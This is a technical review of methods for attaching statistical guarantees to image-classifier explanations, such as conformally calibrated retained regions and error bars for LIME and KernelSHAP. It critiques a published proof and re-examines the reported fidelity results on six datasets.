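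However, the formulas for the summed score are inconsistent. The calibration adds absolute attributions, while the rule for new images adds signed ones. Suppose five features have attributions 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. Their running totals are 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 with absolute values, and 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 with signed values. With a calibrated total of 0.75, absolute values would keep only the first feature. The printed rule keeps every feature whose running total is at most 0.75, so it would drop the second most important feature but keep the fourth and fifth, which count against the class. With a calibrated total of 1.0, it would keep all five. Using absolute values in both places removes the problem.

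### The last step of the proof

Alkhatib and Lowry state as a theorem that if the calibration images and the new image are drawn independently from the same distribution, the retained region omits a feature "important for preserving the model's predicted class" with probability at most the chosen error rate. They take this to mean that the region is sufficient to maintain the prediction in at least, say, 95% of cases.

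The proof begins with the rank argument, which shows that the new image's own highest threshold is unlikely to lie below the calibrated one. In the printed version, ranks are counted from the wrong end, but this is harmless because a new image is as likely to rank among the lowest as among the highest. The next step concerns a feature whose omission changes the prediction. By definition, the region omits this feature exactly when the feature's attribution is below the calibrated threshold. The last step is the claim that the region omits the feature exactly when the image's own highest threshold is below the calibrated one.

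That last step assumes that adding pixels cannot make the class disappear once it has appeared, but this need not be true of a classifier. An example is a new dog picture with the calibrated threshold of 0.21.

| Part of the picture kept | Lowest attribution kept | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of pixels | 0.50 | dog |
| Top 20% | 0.21 | cat |
| Top 30% | 0.14 | dog |
| Whole picture | – | dog |

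The highest threshold that keeps the class is 0.50, well above 0.21, so the picture counts as a success in the proof. But the method keeps the top 20% of pixels, and the model predicts "cat" from these. The second tenth of the pixels might include a striped cushion, or the border between kept and covered pixels might look like a pointed ear.

The rank argument proves only that, with the stated probability, the retained region contains a smaller region from which the model predicts the right class, just as the top 20% of the dog picture contains the top 10%. This doesn't guarantee that the model predicts the right class from the whole retained region, which is the test Alkhatib and Lowry use to measure fidelity.

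In principle the gap can be very large. If each picture kept its class only in a narrow range of thresholds around its own highest one, and when the whole picture was visible, a threshold calibrated on other pictures would almost never fall inside that range. Fidelity would then be close to zero, and the theorem's assumptions allow this. Real classifiers are surely less erratic, but fidelity did fall below the target in many of Alkhatib and Lowry's tests, and class changes of this kind are one possible cause.

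This objection comes from reading the proof. Nobody appears to have published it, or a correction to the theorem.

### Recording where the class first changes

A small change to the calibration closes the gap. The revised calibration starts from the whole picture, removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, and stops when the predicted class first changes. It records the last threshold before the change, so the model predicts its original class at that threshold and at every lower one. For the dog picture, the recorded value is 0.14 instead of 0.50.

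By the rank argument, the new image's recorded threshold is at or above the calibrated one with a probability of at least one minus the error rate. In that case, the class doesn't change at the calibrated threshold, because it never changes at or below the recorded one.

Requiring the class to remain stable can enlarge the region, because it can lower an image's recorded threshold but never raise it, and the same is true of the calibrated threshold. Suppose that two of the ten calibration images lose their class again after it first appears. The image with a threshold of 0.70 is stable only from 0.15 downwards, and the image with 0.41 only from 0.30 downwards. The three lowest thresholds are now 0.12, 0.15 and 0.21, so the calibrated threshold for an error rate of 20% drops from 0.21 to 0.15. Because of one unstable calibration image, the region for every new image must also include the pixels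 with values between 0.15 and 0.21.

If removing only the lowest-ranked 1% of pixels changes the predicted class, the method treats the image as needing nearly all its pixels, even if the model recognises it from the top 5%. If more than a fifth of the calibration images are like this, the method will keep almost all the pixels in most new images.

"Every lower threshold" must also include every threshold the method might use. Alkhatib and Lowry test each image at its own 99 percentiles, so the calibrated threshold generally falls between two of the values that would be tested on a new image. The class could change between those values without affecting the recorded threshold. For pixels, the simplest solution is to test all images at the same fixed list of thresholds, which then includes the calibrated threshold. For superpixels, we can test every region that thresholding can produce. Lowering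 the threshold only adds superpixels to the region, so an image with 50 superpixels has at most 50 different non-empty regions, and testing them all takes fewer queries than the 99 in the original search.

### Losses that rise and fall

The repair is a special case of the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss. Li and Huai used the same calculation for marked words, choosing the least cautious setting that stays within the limit.

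For retained regions, the loss is 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it doesn't. With ten calibration images and a limit of 20%, the total loss over those ten and the new image can be at most 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. The new image could have a loss of 1, which leaves 1.2 for the calibration images, so the class may change for at most one of them.

The guarantee requires a monotone loss, here meaning one that never rises as the region grows. Two examples are the share of marked words that an explanation leaves out and the share of a tumour that a marked area misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated the second loss for a model that finds polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%. The average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, so the method was only slightly stricter than the limit required.

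A change of class is not monotone. In the dog picture, the loss is 0 at the top 10%, 1 at the top 20% and 0 again at the top 30%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss is not monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, this is the repair described above, because the replacement is 1 whenever the class changes at the current threshold or any lower one.

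They warn that the remedy is only powerful if the loss is already nearly monotone. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show how poorly it can perform otherwise. They calibrated an object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. The unmodified method kept 5.1 detections per picture on average, and making the loss monotone raised this to 12.6.

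In return, the average loss on the test pictures exceeded the limit of 0.33 in about 2% of 3,000 random splits, compared with 48% for the unmodified method. The 48% is consistent with that method's guarantee, which limits only the average over all splits. Because that average was close to 0.33, roughly half of the splits could exceed the limit.

### Counting the failures at each threshold

An alternative that leaves the loss unchanged is to count how many calibration images change class at each threshold on a fixed list, then choose the highest threshold with an acceptable count. These counts become more accurate as the calibration set grows, whereas Alkhatib and Lowry's method underestimates the failure rate however many calibration images there are, because it never counts a failure below an image's highest threshold.

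The remaining danger is that, with many thresholds to choose from, a bad one may look good by luck on a small calibration set. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse an example of this, to which we add numbers. Suppose the class changes for half of all images at each of 100 thresholds, independently, and never changes for the whole picture. With ten calibration images and a limit of 20%, a threshold is acceptable if at most one image fails. Any given threshold has about a 1.1% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 66%. When one does, half of the new images change class, so the expected failure rate is 33%. With 100 calibration images, the chance that any threshold passes is negligible.

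Aldirawi and colleagues prove that, for independent images, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most

D = √(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n · log(2m))),

where m is the number of thresholds, n is the number of calibration images and the largest possible loss is 1. One setting on the list must also be safe on average, and keeping the whole picture always is. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, one has to calibrate at 5% minus D.

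| Calibration images | D for 100 thresholds | Error rate left for calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | none |
| 3,188 | 3.2 points | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 3.2% |

The middle row has the size of Alkhatib and Lowry's largest calibration set. With 1,000 images, the correction uses up the entire 5%. A better proof would not remove the correction, because Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the excess is of this order for some distributions. These are worst cases, though, and a real classifier's failure rate probably changes smoothly enough that the actual excess is much smaller.

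Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, reaches a similar result by instead measuring stability, which is how much the loss changes when one image joins or leaves the calibration set. A threshold that barely moves when this happens performs almost as well on the new image as on the calibration images. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 images, his general bound on the excess is about 7.5 points. The bound is much tighter if the average loss crosses the target steeply and only once, because a single image then can't move the threshold far.

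### Testing thresholds one at a time

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) chooses the threshold through a series of hypothesis tests, a method that does not require a monotone loss. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the failure rate exceeds the limit. A threshold becomes eligible if failures on the calibration images are rare enough to make this hypothesis implausible.

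Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the tests need a correction. The simplest, Bonferroni, divides the permitted probability of a mistake by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is more efficient here. It starts with the whole picture, where no image can fail, moves to smaller and smaller regions, and stops at the first threshold that doesn't pass. Each test can use the full permitted probability of a mistake, as long as the order was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data.

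The published method uses a test that works for any loss between 0 and 1, but an exact binomial test is enough for a yes-or-no loss. With 1,000 calibration images, a 5% limit and a 10% permitted probability of a mistake, a threshold passes in fixed-sequence testing if at most 40 images change class. With the Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds, the maximum is 29. Conformal risk control would allow 49, but only for a monotone loss.

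Conformal risk control limits the failure rate averaged over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, whereas *Learn then Test* limits it for the calibration set one has, except in the 10% of cases where that set is misleading. A hospital that calibrates once and then uses the threshold for years would probably prefer the guarantee from *Learn then Test*. However, that method assumes that images are independent draws from one distribution, while conformal risk control assumes only that they are exchangeable.

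Brief changes of class affect testing less than they affect the repair. Suppose 10% of images change class once, each at a single threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly over 20 places on the list. At any one threshold, only 0.5% of images fail for this reason, and the test there counts only those. The repair also counts every image that changes class at a lower threshold, which near the top of the list brings the total to the full 10%, twice a limit of 5%. With around a thousand calibration images, fixed-sequence testing therefore seems the best of these options. With only 30, it would be useless, because even a threshold with no failures would not pass at a limit of 5%.

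### Checking the new picture directly

All of these methods calibrate a threshold so that the predicted class will probably stay the same on a new picture. But anyone with access to the model can check whether it does with a single query.

One could also repeat the whole search for each new picture. At 1,000 queries a second, trying 99 thresholds takes about a tenth of a second. The resulting region certainly keeps the class, so it needs no statistical guarantee. For most pictures it is also smaller than the region from the calibrated threshold, which has to be low enough for difficult pictures too.

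A calibrated threshold is still useful when the model is slow or unavailable at the time of explanation. An explainer network such as FastSHAP produces a heatmap in one pass, and the threshold turns it into a region without further queries. Calibration also lets us compare explainers by the average size of their regions, as interval width does for tables. Size is the measure to compare because, with a valid calibration, any explainer can reach 95% fidelity if it keeps enough of the picture. Alkhatib and Lowry note that an explainer with random scores might have to keep all of it.

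### Prototype networks and the true class

A related method uses the true class in place of the missing ground-truth explanations. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that first compute a short list of concepts and then predict the class from these concepts alone. Such networks are self-explaining because the concepts are a step in the computation rather than a post-hoc addition.

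If people have labelled the concepts, the labels serve as reference explanations. Qian and colleagues used labels from two public image collections. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network had to predict which of five ranges, such as 4–5, a digit belonged to, and the concept was the digit itself. In CIFAR-100, it had to predict one of 20 superclasses, such as "people", and the concept was one of 100 finer classes, such as "baby" or "girl".

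The error score measures how far the network's scores for the most important concepts fall short of 1. Qian and colleagues calibrated it on a tenth of the data to obtain a set of concepts for each new image. With a target error of 10%, the sets missed 9.4% of the true concepts on MNIST and 9.1% on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, averaged over ten runs. They also tested a naive method that adds concepts until the network's uncalibrated scores reach the desired total. It missed 0.3% on MNIST and 10.0% on CIFAR-100. With a 5% target, the naive method missed 7.3% on CIFAR-100, while the calibrated sets missed 4.4%.

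Other self-explaining networks learn their concepts without labels. A prototype network compresses each image into a list of numbers and measures the list's distance from each learned prototype, a typical point in the same space. It predicts the class from these distances. Nobody can say what the correct distances are, so there is no reference explanation.

Qian and colleagues instead measure how much the distances would have to change for the network to predict the true class with a small loss. Suppose there are two prototypes, one for each class, and the network predicts the class of the nearer one. If an image of the first class is at distance 4 from its own prototype and 3 from the other, a total change of slightly more than 1 corrects the prediction, so the score is slightly above 1, or higher if the network has to be confident. The score is 0 for an image that the network already classifies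 correctly and confidently.

The calibration finds an amount of change that is enough for, say, 90% of images. For a new image, the method collects every class that the network would predict after a change of at most this amount. Allowing a larger change can only add classes, so nothing like the dog picture that briefly turns into a cat can happen here.

During calibration, the method searches for these changes by following the gradient from the image's own distances, and it may miss the smallest sufficient change. If it does, the score is too large, which only makes the final sets larger. But on a new image, the method searches separately for each class and leaves out any class it fails to reach, even if a suitable change exists. The guarantee holds for exactly computed sets, so these failures could push coverage below 90%.

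Unlike Alkhatib and Lowry, Qian and colleagues need the true class for calibration, but class labels are far easier to collect than reference explanations. The larger difference from their version with labelled concepts is that the user no longer gets a set of concepts that probably contains the true ones. The user instead gets a set of classes that probably contains the true class, and no range for any of the distances that make up the explanation.

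## How prediction-based calibration performed on six image datasets

The proof does not establish how often a real classifier recognises a class from a few pixels and then stops recognising it as more pixels appear, so Alkhatib and Lowry tested how close the calibrated regions come to their target on six public image collections. For each collection, they trained a ResNet50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, and explained its predictions with Saliency, Input×Gradient, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and FastSHAP. They combined every explainer with all four scores (pixelwise, superpixel, scaled and summed) and used the SLIC algorithm to divide the images into superpixels.

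| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Calibration images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 10 | 19,895 | 1,336 | 3,900 |
| Cards | 53 | 6,099 | 1,525 | 265 |
| Dogs and Cats | 2 | 23,500 | 3,188 | 9,312 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 8,522 | 2,924 | 1,001 |
| Flowers 102 | 102 | 1,020 | 1,568 | 4,581 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37 | 3,312 | 936 | 2,733 |

On the test images, they measured fidelity and the average share of each image that was retained. Most results are for a 95% confidence level, which means an acceptable error rate of 5%.

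The experiment first appeared in a September 2025 preprint, which is the source of the numbers below. A later version, *Turning Feature Attributions into Sufficient Explanations Using Conformal Prediction*, was published in *Proceedings of the Fifteenth Symposium on Conformal and Probabilistic Prediction with Applications* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2026). Its abstract repeats the main findings but replaces the preprint's claim that users can "directly control the fidelity" of explanations with the claim that they can "assign confidence levels" to the important regions. The preprint's fidelity figures support the more modest claim.

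### How much of the picture remains

With the superpixel score at 95% confidence, the average retained region covered the following percentages of the picture.

| Dataset | FastSHAP | Input×Gradient | Saliency | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 24.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 94.5 |
| Cards | 65.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 98.9 |
| Dogs and Cats | 36.1 | 46.1 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 95.5 |
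| Imagenette | 36.7 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 64.1 | 95.5 |
| Flowers 102 | 94.8 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 82.2 | 95.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 56.6 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 95.9 |

FastSHAP had the smallest regions on every dataset except Flowers 102. A region covering 24% of an animal photograph could be useful for finding out which parts of the image the network needs, but one covering 95% of a flower photograph is almost useless for that purpose. The Flowers 102 network had only ten training pictures per class on average, so its predictions may change easily, but Alkhatib and Lowry do not report how accurate any of the networks were.

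According to the abstract, FastSHAP "consistently outperforms" the other explainers in both size and fidelity, but the fidelity results don't support this. With the superpixel score, FastSHAP had the lowest fidelity of the five explainers on Animals 10 (93.0%, against 94.6% to 95.7% for the others) and on Oxford-IIIT Pet (90.5%, against 92.4% to 96.4%). Its lower fidelity also makes the sizes harder to compare, because an explainer that misses the target more often can produce smaller regions.

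One way to correct for this is to compare FastSHAP's results at a stricter setting with the other methods' results at 95% confidence. On Animals 10 at 99% confidence, FastSHAP's regions covered 49% of the picture with a fidelity of 97.4%, which was better on both measures than all four competitors at 95%. On Oxford-IIIT Pet, its lead may disappear. Saliency kept 67% of the picture with a fidelity of 93.9%, and a rough interpolation between FastSHAP's results at 95% and 99% confidence suggests that FastSHAP would have needed around 70% to match that fidelity. FastSHAP does better with the scaled score on the same dataset, where it kept 55% of the picture and GradientSHAP kept 68%, with nearly the same fidelity of about 91%.

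FastSHAP's success is not very surprising, because its training and the fidelity check both use masked images, whereas Saliency measures only the effect of tiny changes to pixels. Small regions don't show that FastSHAP's attributions are closer to the exact Shapley values or to how much the model depends on each part of an image.

A control with random scores would also have helped, because a two-class network might recognise a cat from a random half of the superpixels. If so, the 50% that Saliency kept on Dogs and Cats would be no better than a random selection.

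### KernelSHAP's whole pictures and empty pictures

KernelSHAP kept about 95% of the picture almost everywhere, which might suggest that it trimmed a little off each one. The standard deviations rule this out. With the scaled score on Dogs and Cats, the mean size was 0.957 and the standard deviation across pictures was 0.202. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(1 − m)), and it reaches this maximum only if every value is either 0 or 1. Here the maximum is

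√(0.957 × 0.043) = 0.203.

The reported standard deviation is so close to the maximum possible for its mean that nearly every region must have covered either almost the whole image (about 96% of regions) or almost none of it (about 4%). FastSHAP's regions, on the same dataset and with the same score, had a mean size of 0.283 and a standard deviation of 0.110, far below the maximum of 0.450, so their sizes varied around a typical value.

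KernelSHAP's fidelity in this case was 95.8%, close to the target and higher than FastSHAP's 94.3%. But this nearly matched the share of pictures that KernelSHAP left whole, and the same was true of the scaled score on Animals 10, Imagenette, Flowers 102 and Oxford-IIIT Pet. A network naturally predicts the same class from a picture that is still almost whole, so KernelSHAP's fidelity is little evidence of whether it found the important parts.

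This pattern would arise if the heatmaps were nearly flat, with almost all pixels in a picture having the same attribution, and if this common value differed from picture to picture. Calibration at 95% confidence would then set a threshold that is below the common value in about 95% of pictures, where it keeps everything, and above it in the other 5%, where it keeps nothing.

Flat heatmaps could result from too few queries, because a regression with far fewer queries than features can't separate the effects of most features. Alkhatib and Lowry do not say how many queries KernelSHAP made per image or whether it scored single pixels or larger areas, so KernelSHAP's poor results may reflect the computing budget more than the method.

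The result is stranger for KernelSHAP with the unscaled superpixel score on Dogs and Cats. The mean of 0.955 and standard deviation of 0.207 again imply that about 4.5% of the regions, or some 420 pictures, were nearly empty. Yet the reported fidelity is 1, so the network kept its prediction for practically all of them. This could happen if the network predicts the same class for an empty picture as for those 420, for example "cat". The scores for a whole cat picture and an empty one would then differ little, so the Shapley values would have a small total and tend to fall below the threshold, but emptying the picture wouldn't change the prediction. With the scaled score, which removes such differences in magnitude, the network did change its prediction for almost all of the empty pictures.

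The summed score led to similar extremes even with FastSHAP. On Animals 10, the mean region size was 0.739 with a standard deviation of 0.390, close to 0.439, the maximum possible for sizes between 0 and 1 with that mean. The average of 74% is therefore misleading, because a user would often see nearly the whole image and sometimes very little of it.

### Fidelity below the target

At 95% confidence, FastSHAP's fidelity ranged from 90.5% to 97.0% with the superpixel score and from 84.8% to 98.1% with the pixelwise score. Some deviation from 95% is inevitable because the calibration and test sets are random samples.

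For Animals 10 we can work out how much to expect. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, also published in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, gives the exact distribution of the coverage that a calibration set produces. For independent images and scores without ties, it is a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, where n is the number of calibration images and k is the rank of the chosen score, counted from the end that makes a higher rank more cautious. Here n is 1,336 and k is 1,271, so coverage has a mean of 95.1% and a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Measuring a true rate of 95% on 3,900 test images adds an error of 0.35 points. Together they give

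√(0.6² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.7 points.

Pixelwise fidelity on Animals 10 was 86.9%, which is 8.1 points below the target. That gap is more than eleven times the sampling error, so chance can't explain it. The last column of the following table gives the same calculation for the other datasets. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Superpixel fidelity | Pixelwise fidelity | Sampling error |
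|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 93.0 | 86.9 | 0.7 |
| Cards | 97.0 | 93.6 | 1.4 |
| Dogs and Cats | 94.9 | 88.7 | 0.4 |
| Imagenette | 96.0 | 84.8 | 0.8 |
| Flowers 102 | 92.7 | 98.1 | 0.6 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 90.5 | 87.6 | 0.8 |

The pixelwise score fell far short of its target on four of the six datasets. Alkhatib and Lowry point out that the superpixel score did better, but it still missed the target by more than chance would explain on Oxford-IIIT Pet and Flowers 102, and probably on Animals 10.

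The preprint contains two conflicting sets of fidelity figures for Cards. In the comparison of explainers, the superpixel values for FastSHAP, GradientSHAP, Saliency and Input×Gradient are 98.5%, 97.0%, 93.6% and 85.7%. These are identical to FastSHAP's values at confidence levels of 99%, 95%, 90% and 85% in another table. The other three scores repeat in the same way, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The values for Cards above come from the table of confidence levels, and the fidelity of the three gradient-based explainers on Cards is unknown.

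### Why the pixelwise score falls short

The most likely cause is the gap in the proof, since adding pixels can make a correct prediction wrong. If the calibration and test images are exchangeable, about 95% of test images on Animals 10 have a retained region that contains a smaller region from which the network predicts the right class. But the network predicted the right class from the whole retained region in only 86.9% of test images. In at least 8% of them, then, it must have predicted the right class from some of the retained pixels but the wrong class from all of them.

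The figure is higher with other explainers. GradientSHAP's pixelwise regions on Dogs and Cats covered 88% of the picture on average, yet the network still recognised the class in only 78.7% of cases. By the same reasoning, for at least 16% of the pictures, the network recognised the class from fewer pixels but no longer did so when more were added, although it had only two classes to distinguish.

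On Flowers 102, removing a small share of the pixels could change the prediction. With the pixelwise score, Input×Gradient kept 99.0% of the pixels, and fidelity was 78.8%. GradientSHAP with the summed score is a clearer example because it kept 99% of every image, with a standard deviation of zero, and the class still changed in 24% of them. In a 224 × 224 image, the missing 1% is about 500 pixels.

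On Flowers 102, repairing the calibration to record where the class first changes would make the guarantee valid, but only by keeping nearly all of every photograph. The repair should enlarge the explanations much less with superpixels on Dogs and Cats, where FastSHAP's fidelity of 94.9% gives little sign of such reversals.

Superpixels may do better because there are only about 50 of them, so the class has fewer chances to flip as the threshold falls. Another possible reason is that connected patches look more like ordinary photographs. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

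Another possible cause is the published code, which implements the superpixel score and takes a plain 5th percentile of the calibration thresholds. With 1,336 calibration images, it should take the 66th lowest threshold, but the percentile function interpolates between the 67th and 68th, which raises the expected error rate from 4.9% to 5.1%. Even with the smallest calibration set, of 936 images, the difference is only 0.2 points. This mistake is far too small to matter here, assuming that the code for the other scores works the same way. Such mistakes have a larger effect when the calibration set is small. *Corrected Max-Rank for Finite-Sample Conformal Prediction* corrects a threshold that was one rank too small in a different conformal method, and its experiments show the largest effects when there are few calibration cases.

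An unlucky or badly shuffled split between calibration and test images could also lower fidelity. Alkhatib and Lowry don't describe how they made the split, and they seem to have made it only once per dataset. But a bad split should affect all the scores, and on Imagenette FastSHAP reached 96.0% with superpixels and 84.8% with pixels. The split therefore probably doesn't explain the largest shortfall in the table. Repeating the experiment over many random splits would settle this, and it would take little work because the networks and heatmaps could stay the same.

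### From 85% to 99% confidence

A user who wants smaller regions can accept more errors. On Animals 10, FastSHAP gave these results, again in percent.

| Confidence level | Superpixel size | Superpixel fidelity | Pixelwise size | Pixelwise fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 14.2 | 84.4 | 11.8 | 74.3 |
| 90 | 17.5 | 88.2 | 16.6 | 79.8 |
| 95 | 24.4 | 93.0 | 30.2 | 86.9 |
| 99 | 49.0 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 95.2 |

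Raising the confidence level from 85% to 95% enlarges the superpixel regions by about ten points. Raising it from 95% to 99% doubles their size, because the shared threshold then has to work for a few very difficult images.

At 95% confidence, the pixelwise and superpixel scores differ by six points in fidelity, although their regions are similar in size, at 24% and 30% of the picture. The pixelwise score reached an actual fidelity of about 95% only at the 99% setting, where its region covered 83% of the picture. The superpixel score would probably have reached the same fidelity with a region covering about 35%.

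Fidelity was sometimes well above the target. On Dogs and Cats at 85% confidence, FastSHAP's superpixel regions preserved the class in 90.3% of pictures, too large an excess to be chance. This is odd because calibration records the smallest tested region that preserves the class, so a new picture's retained region should fail if it is smaller than that. Such a region can pass only if calibration never tested one like it, and the search doesn't test an empty picture because it starts at the top 1% of pixels. The extra successes may therefore be nearly empty regions in pictures whose class the network also assigns to an empty picture, as with KernelSHAP. A user would count these as failures, since an empty region explains nothing.

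On Flowers 102 with the summed score, the confidence level had no effect on FastSHAP, which kept 99% of every picture and had a fidelity of 95.6% at all four levels.

Adjusting the confidence level usually moves fidelity in the right direction, but the level doesn't reliably predict the fidelity achieved. Anyone using the method should therefore measure fidelity on separate images and report that figure. If they adjust the confidence level based on that measurement, those images become calibration data, and the reported figure must come from images that weren't used to choose the level.

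## Error bars from repeated queries to the model

LIME and KernelSHAP compute attributions from random queries to the model, so their attributions vary from run to run. The variation among the queries within a single run is enough to estimate the size of this variation. The estimate requires no reference explanations or calibration images, because an attribution computed from random queries is a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll.

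### 400 queries and an interval of ±0.039

Suppose we want to know how much one superpixel adds to the score for "horse". For each query, we cover each superpixel with probability one half and record the model's score. We then subtract 0.5 from the score, double the result, and reverse its sign if the superpixel of interest is covered. The average of these numbers estimates the mean score with the superpixel visible minus the mean score with it covered.

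If the numbers have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 400 of them has a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.02. Averages of many independent draws are approximately normally distributed, so a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.039, on each side of the average. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many queries, 1,600 in total.

Whether ±0.039 is good enough depends on the number of superpixels. With 50 superpixels, Shapley values for a predicted probability average at most 0.02, so an interval of ±0.039 can separate only the few largest attributions from zero. Reducing it to ±0.0039 takes 40,000 queries, or 40 seconds at 1,000 queries a second.

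The method works only for explainers that sample, which include GradientSHAP but not Saliency, Input×Gradient or a trained FastSHAP network.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, obtained intervals for LIME and KernelSHAP by making the regression behind them Bayesian. They describe a partly covered picture by a list z, with a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each covered one, and assume that

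score = φ·z + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z).

Here φ is the list of attributions and π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the picture. An ordinary classifier has no random noise, so ε is the part of the score that the linear formula misses. Because the pictures are random, ε affects the attributions much as noise would.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any data. This one centres the attributions on zero with variance σ² and says almost nothing about σ². The queries turn the prior into a posterior distribution. For a given σ², the posterior for the attributions is normal with mean φ̂ and covariance Vσ², where

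V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWy.

Z has one row for each query, W has the weights on its diagonal, y lists the scores, and I is an identity matrix that comes from the prior. The mean φ̂ is the usual weighted regression estimate shrunk towards zero, and the shrinkage decreases as queries accumulate. To get a 95% credible interval for a superpixel, the method draws many values from the posterior and finds the range that holds 95% of them. The method is called BayesLIME when it uses LIME's weights and BayesSHAP when it uses KernelSHAP's.

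After a short first run, the same quantities predict how many more queries the user needs:

G = 4s² / (p · (h/1.96)²) − S.

S is the number of queries so far, s² is the average squared error of the linear formula, p is the average weight and h is the desired half-width of the interval. If the linear formula is typically off by 0.2, the average weight is 1 and the user wants ±0.0196, the total is 0.16/0.0001 = 1,600 queries, so a user who has already made 200 needs 1,400 more. Slack and colleagues describe h as the width of the interval, but in their formula for the number of queries it is half the width. A user who wants a full width of 0.1 and enters 0.1 will therefore get ±0.1, and would need four times as many queries in total to get ±0.05.

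They tested this on handwritten fours from MNIST, starting with 200 queries per image. The predicted number of further queries ranged across images from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest requirement and from 200 to 20,000 for stricter ones. Using the predicted number gave intervals close to the requested size. A fixed number of queries would therefore be too many for some images and far too few for others.

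Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by treating attributions from 10,000 queries as the true values and counting how often the 95% intervals from 100 queries contained them. Each image had 20 superpixels. The table gives the percentages.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal records) | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, digits 1 to 7 | 95.2 to 97.2 | 90.1 to 98.4 |
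| ImageNet, corn | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, broccoli | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet, French bulldog | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, scuba diver | 92.4 | 94.6 |

The paper that introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP calls both methods well calibrated. That is fair for BayesLIME, but on the broccoli photographs BayesSHAP's 95% intervals missed the long-run value 10.8% of the time, more than twice the intended 5%. The paper's text also gives this 89.2% coverage as BayesSHAP's lowest, although its table lists 87.9% for COMPAS.

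One possible reason for BayesSHAP's shortfall is that its regression treats weights as a measure of precision. With 20 superpixels, KernelSHAP gives a picture with one visible superpixel nearly 49,000 times the weight of a picture with ten. The model behind the interval therefore assumes that the linear formula's error is about 220 times smaller for the nearly empty picture. There is no reason for a classifier to behave like this.

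The choice of prior can also reduce coverage. On the handwritten fours, BayesLIME's intervals had 95.7% coverage with a nearly uninformative prior and 72.2% with a strong prior favouring very small errors. The weak default prior is therefore the better choice unless users have real information about the model.

### Splitting a KernelSHAP run into batches

In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) estimate the error without assuming a distribution for the linear fit's residuals. They divide a run of n queries into batches of m, compute attributions from each batch separately, and measure how much these vary. The variance of the attribution from the full run is approximately m/n times the variance between batches.

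For example, a run of 10,000 queries can be split into 25 batches of 400. If a superpixel's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the batches, its standard error for the full run is 0.05/√25 = 0.01, and the 95% interval is about ±0.02. The batches use the run's own queries, so computing the error bar takes almost no extra computation.

Scaling by m/n assumes that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Covert and Lee could not prove this for KernelSHAP, because it estimates two interacting quantities from the same sample, but they found on three tabular datasets that the variance times the number of queries stayed roughly constant. They proved the proportionality for a modified version that calculates one of the two quantities exactly. The modified version is also unbiased, but on their data it needed 24 to about 1,270 times as many queries as the original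 for the same accuracy.

Differences between batches show variance but not a bias that affects every batch equally. To check for such bias, Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction about a person's income and compared the results with a converged run. Nearly all of the error was variance.

They also propose ending the run when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If the largest standard error in the example is 0.01 and the gap is 0.5, the ratio is 2%. Reaching 1% takes four times as many queries, so the forecast total is 40,000. In their tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as the run went on.

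This rule would have been informative for the KernelSHAP heatmaps on the six image datasets, which seem to have been nearly flat. When the differences between attributions are mostly noise, the standard error is large compared with those differences, so the rule does not stop the run.

Covert and Lee reduced the number of queries further by pairing each randomly masked input with its complement, which swaps the visible and masked features. This cut the queries KernelSHAP needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14 on four tabular datasets, and about 9 on average. The two inputs in a pair are not independent, so the error bar has to be calculated with each pair counted as a single draw.

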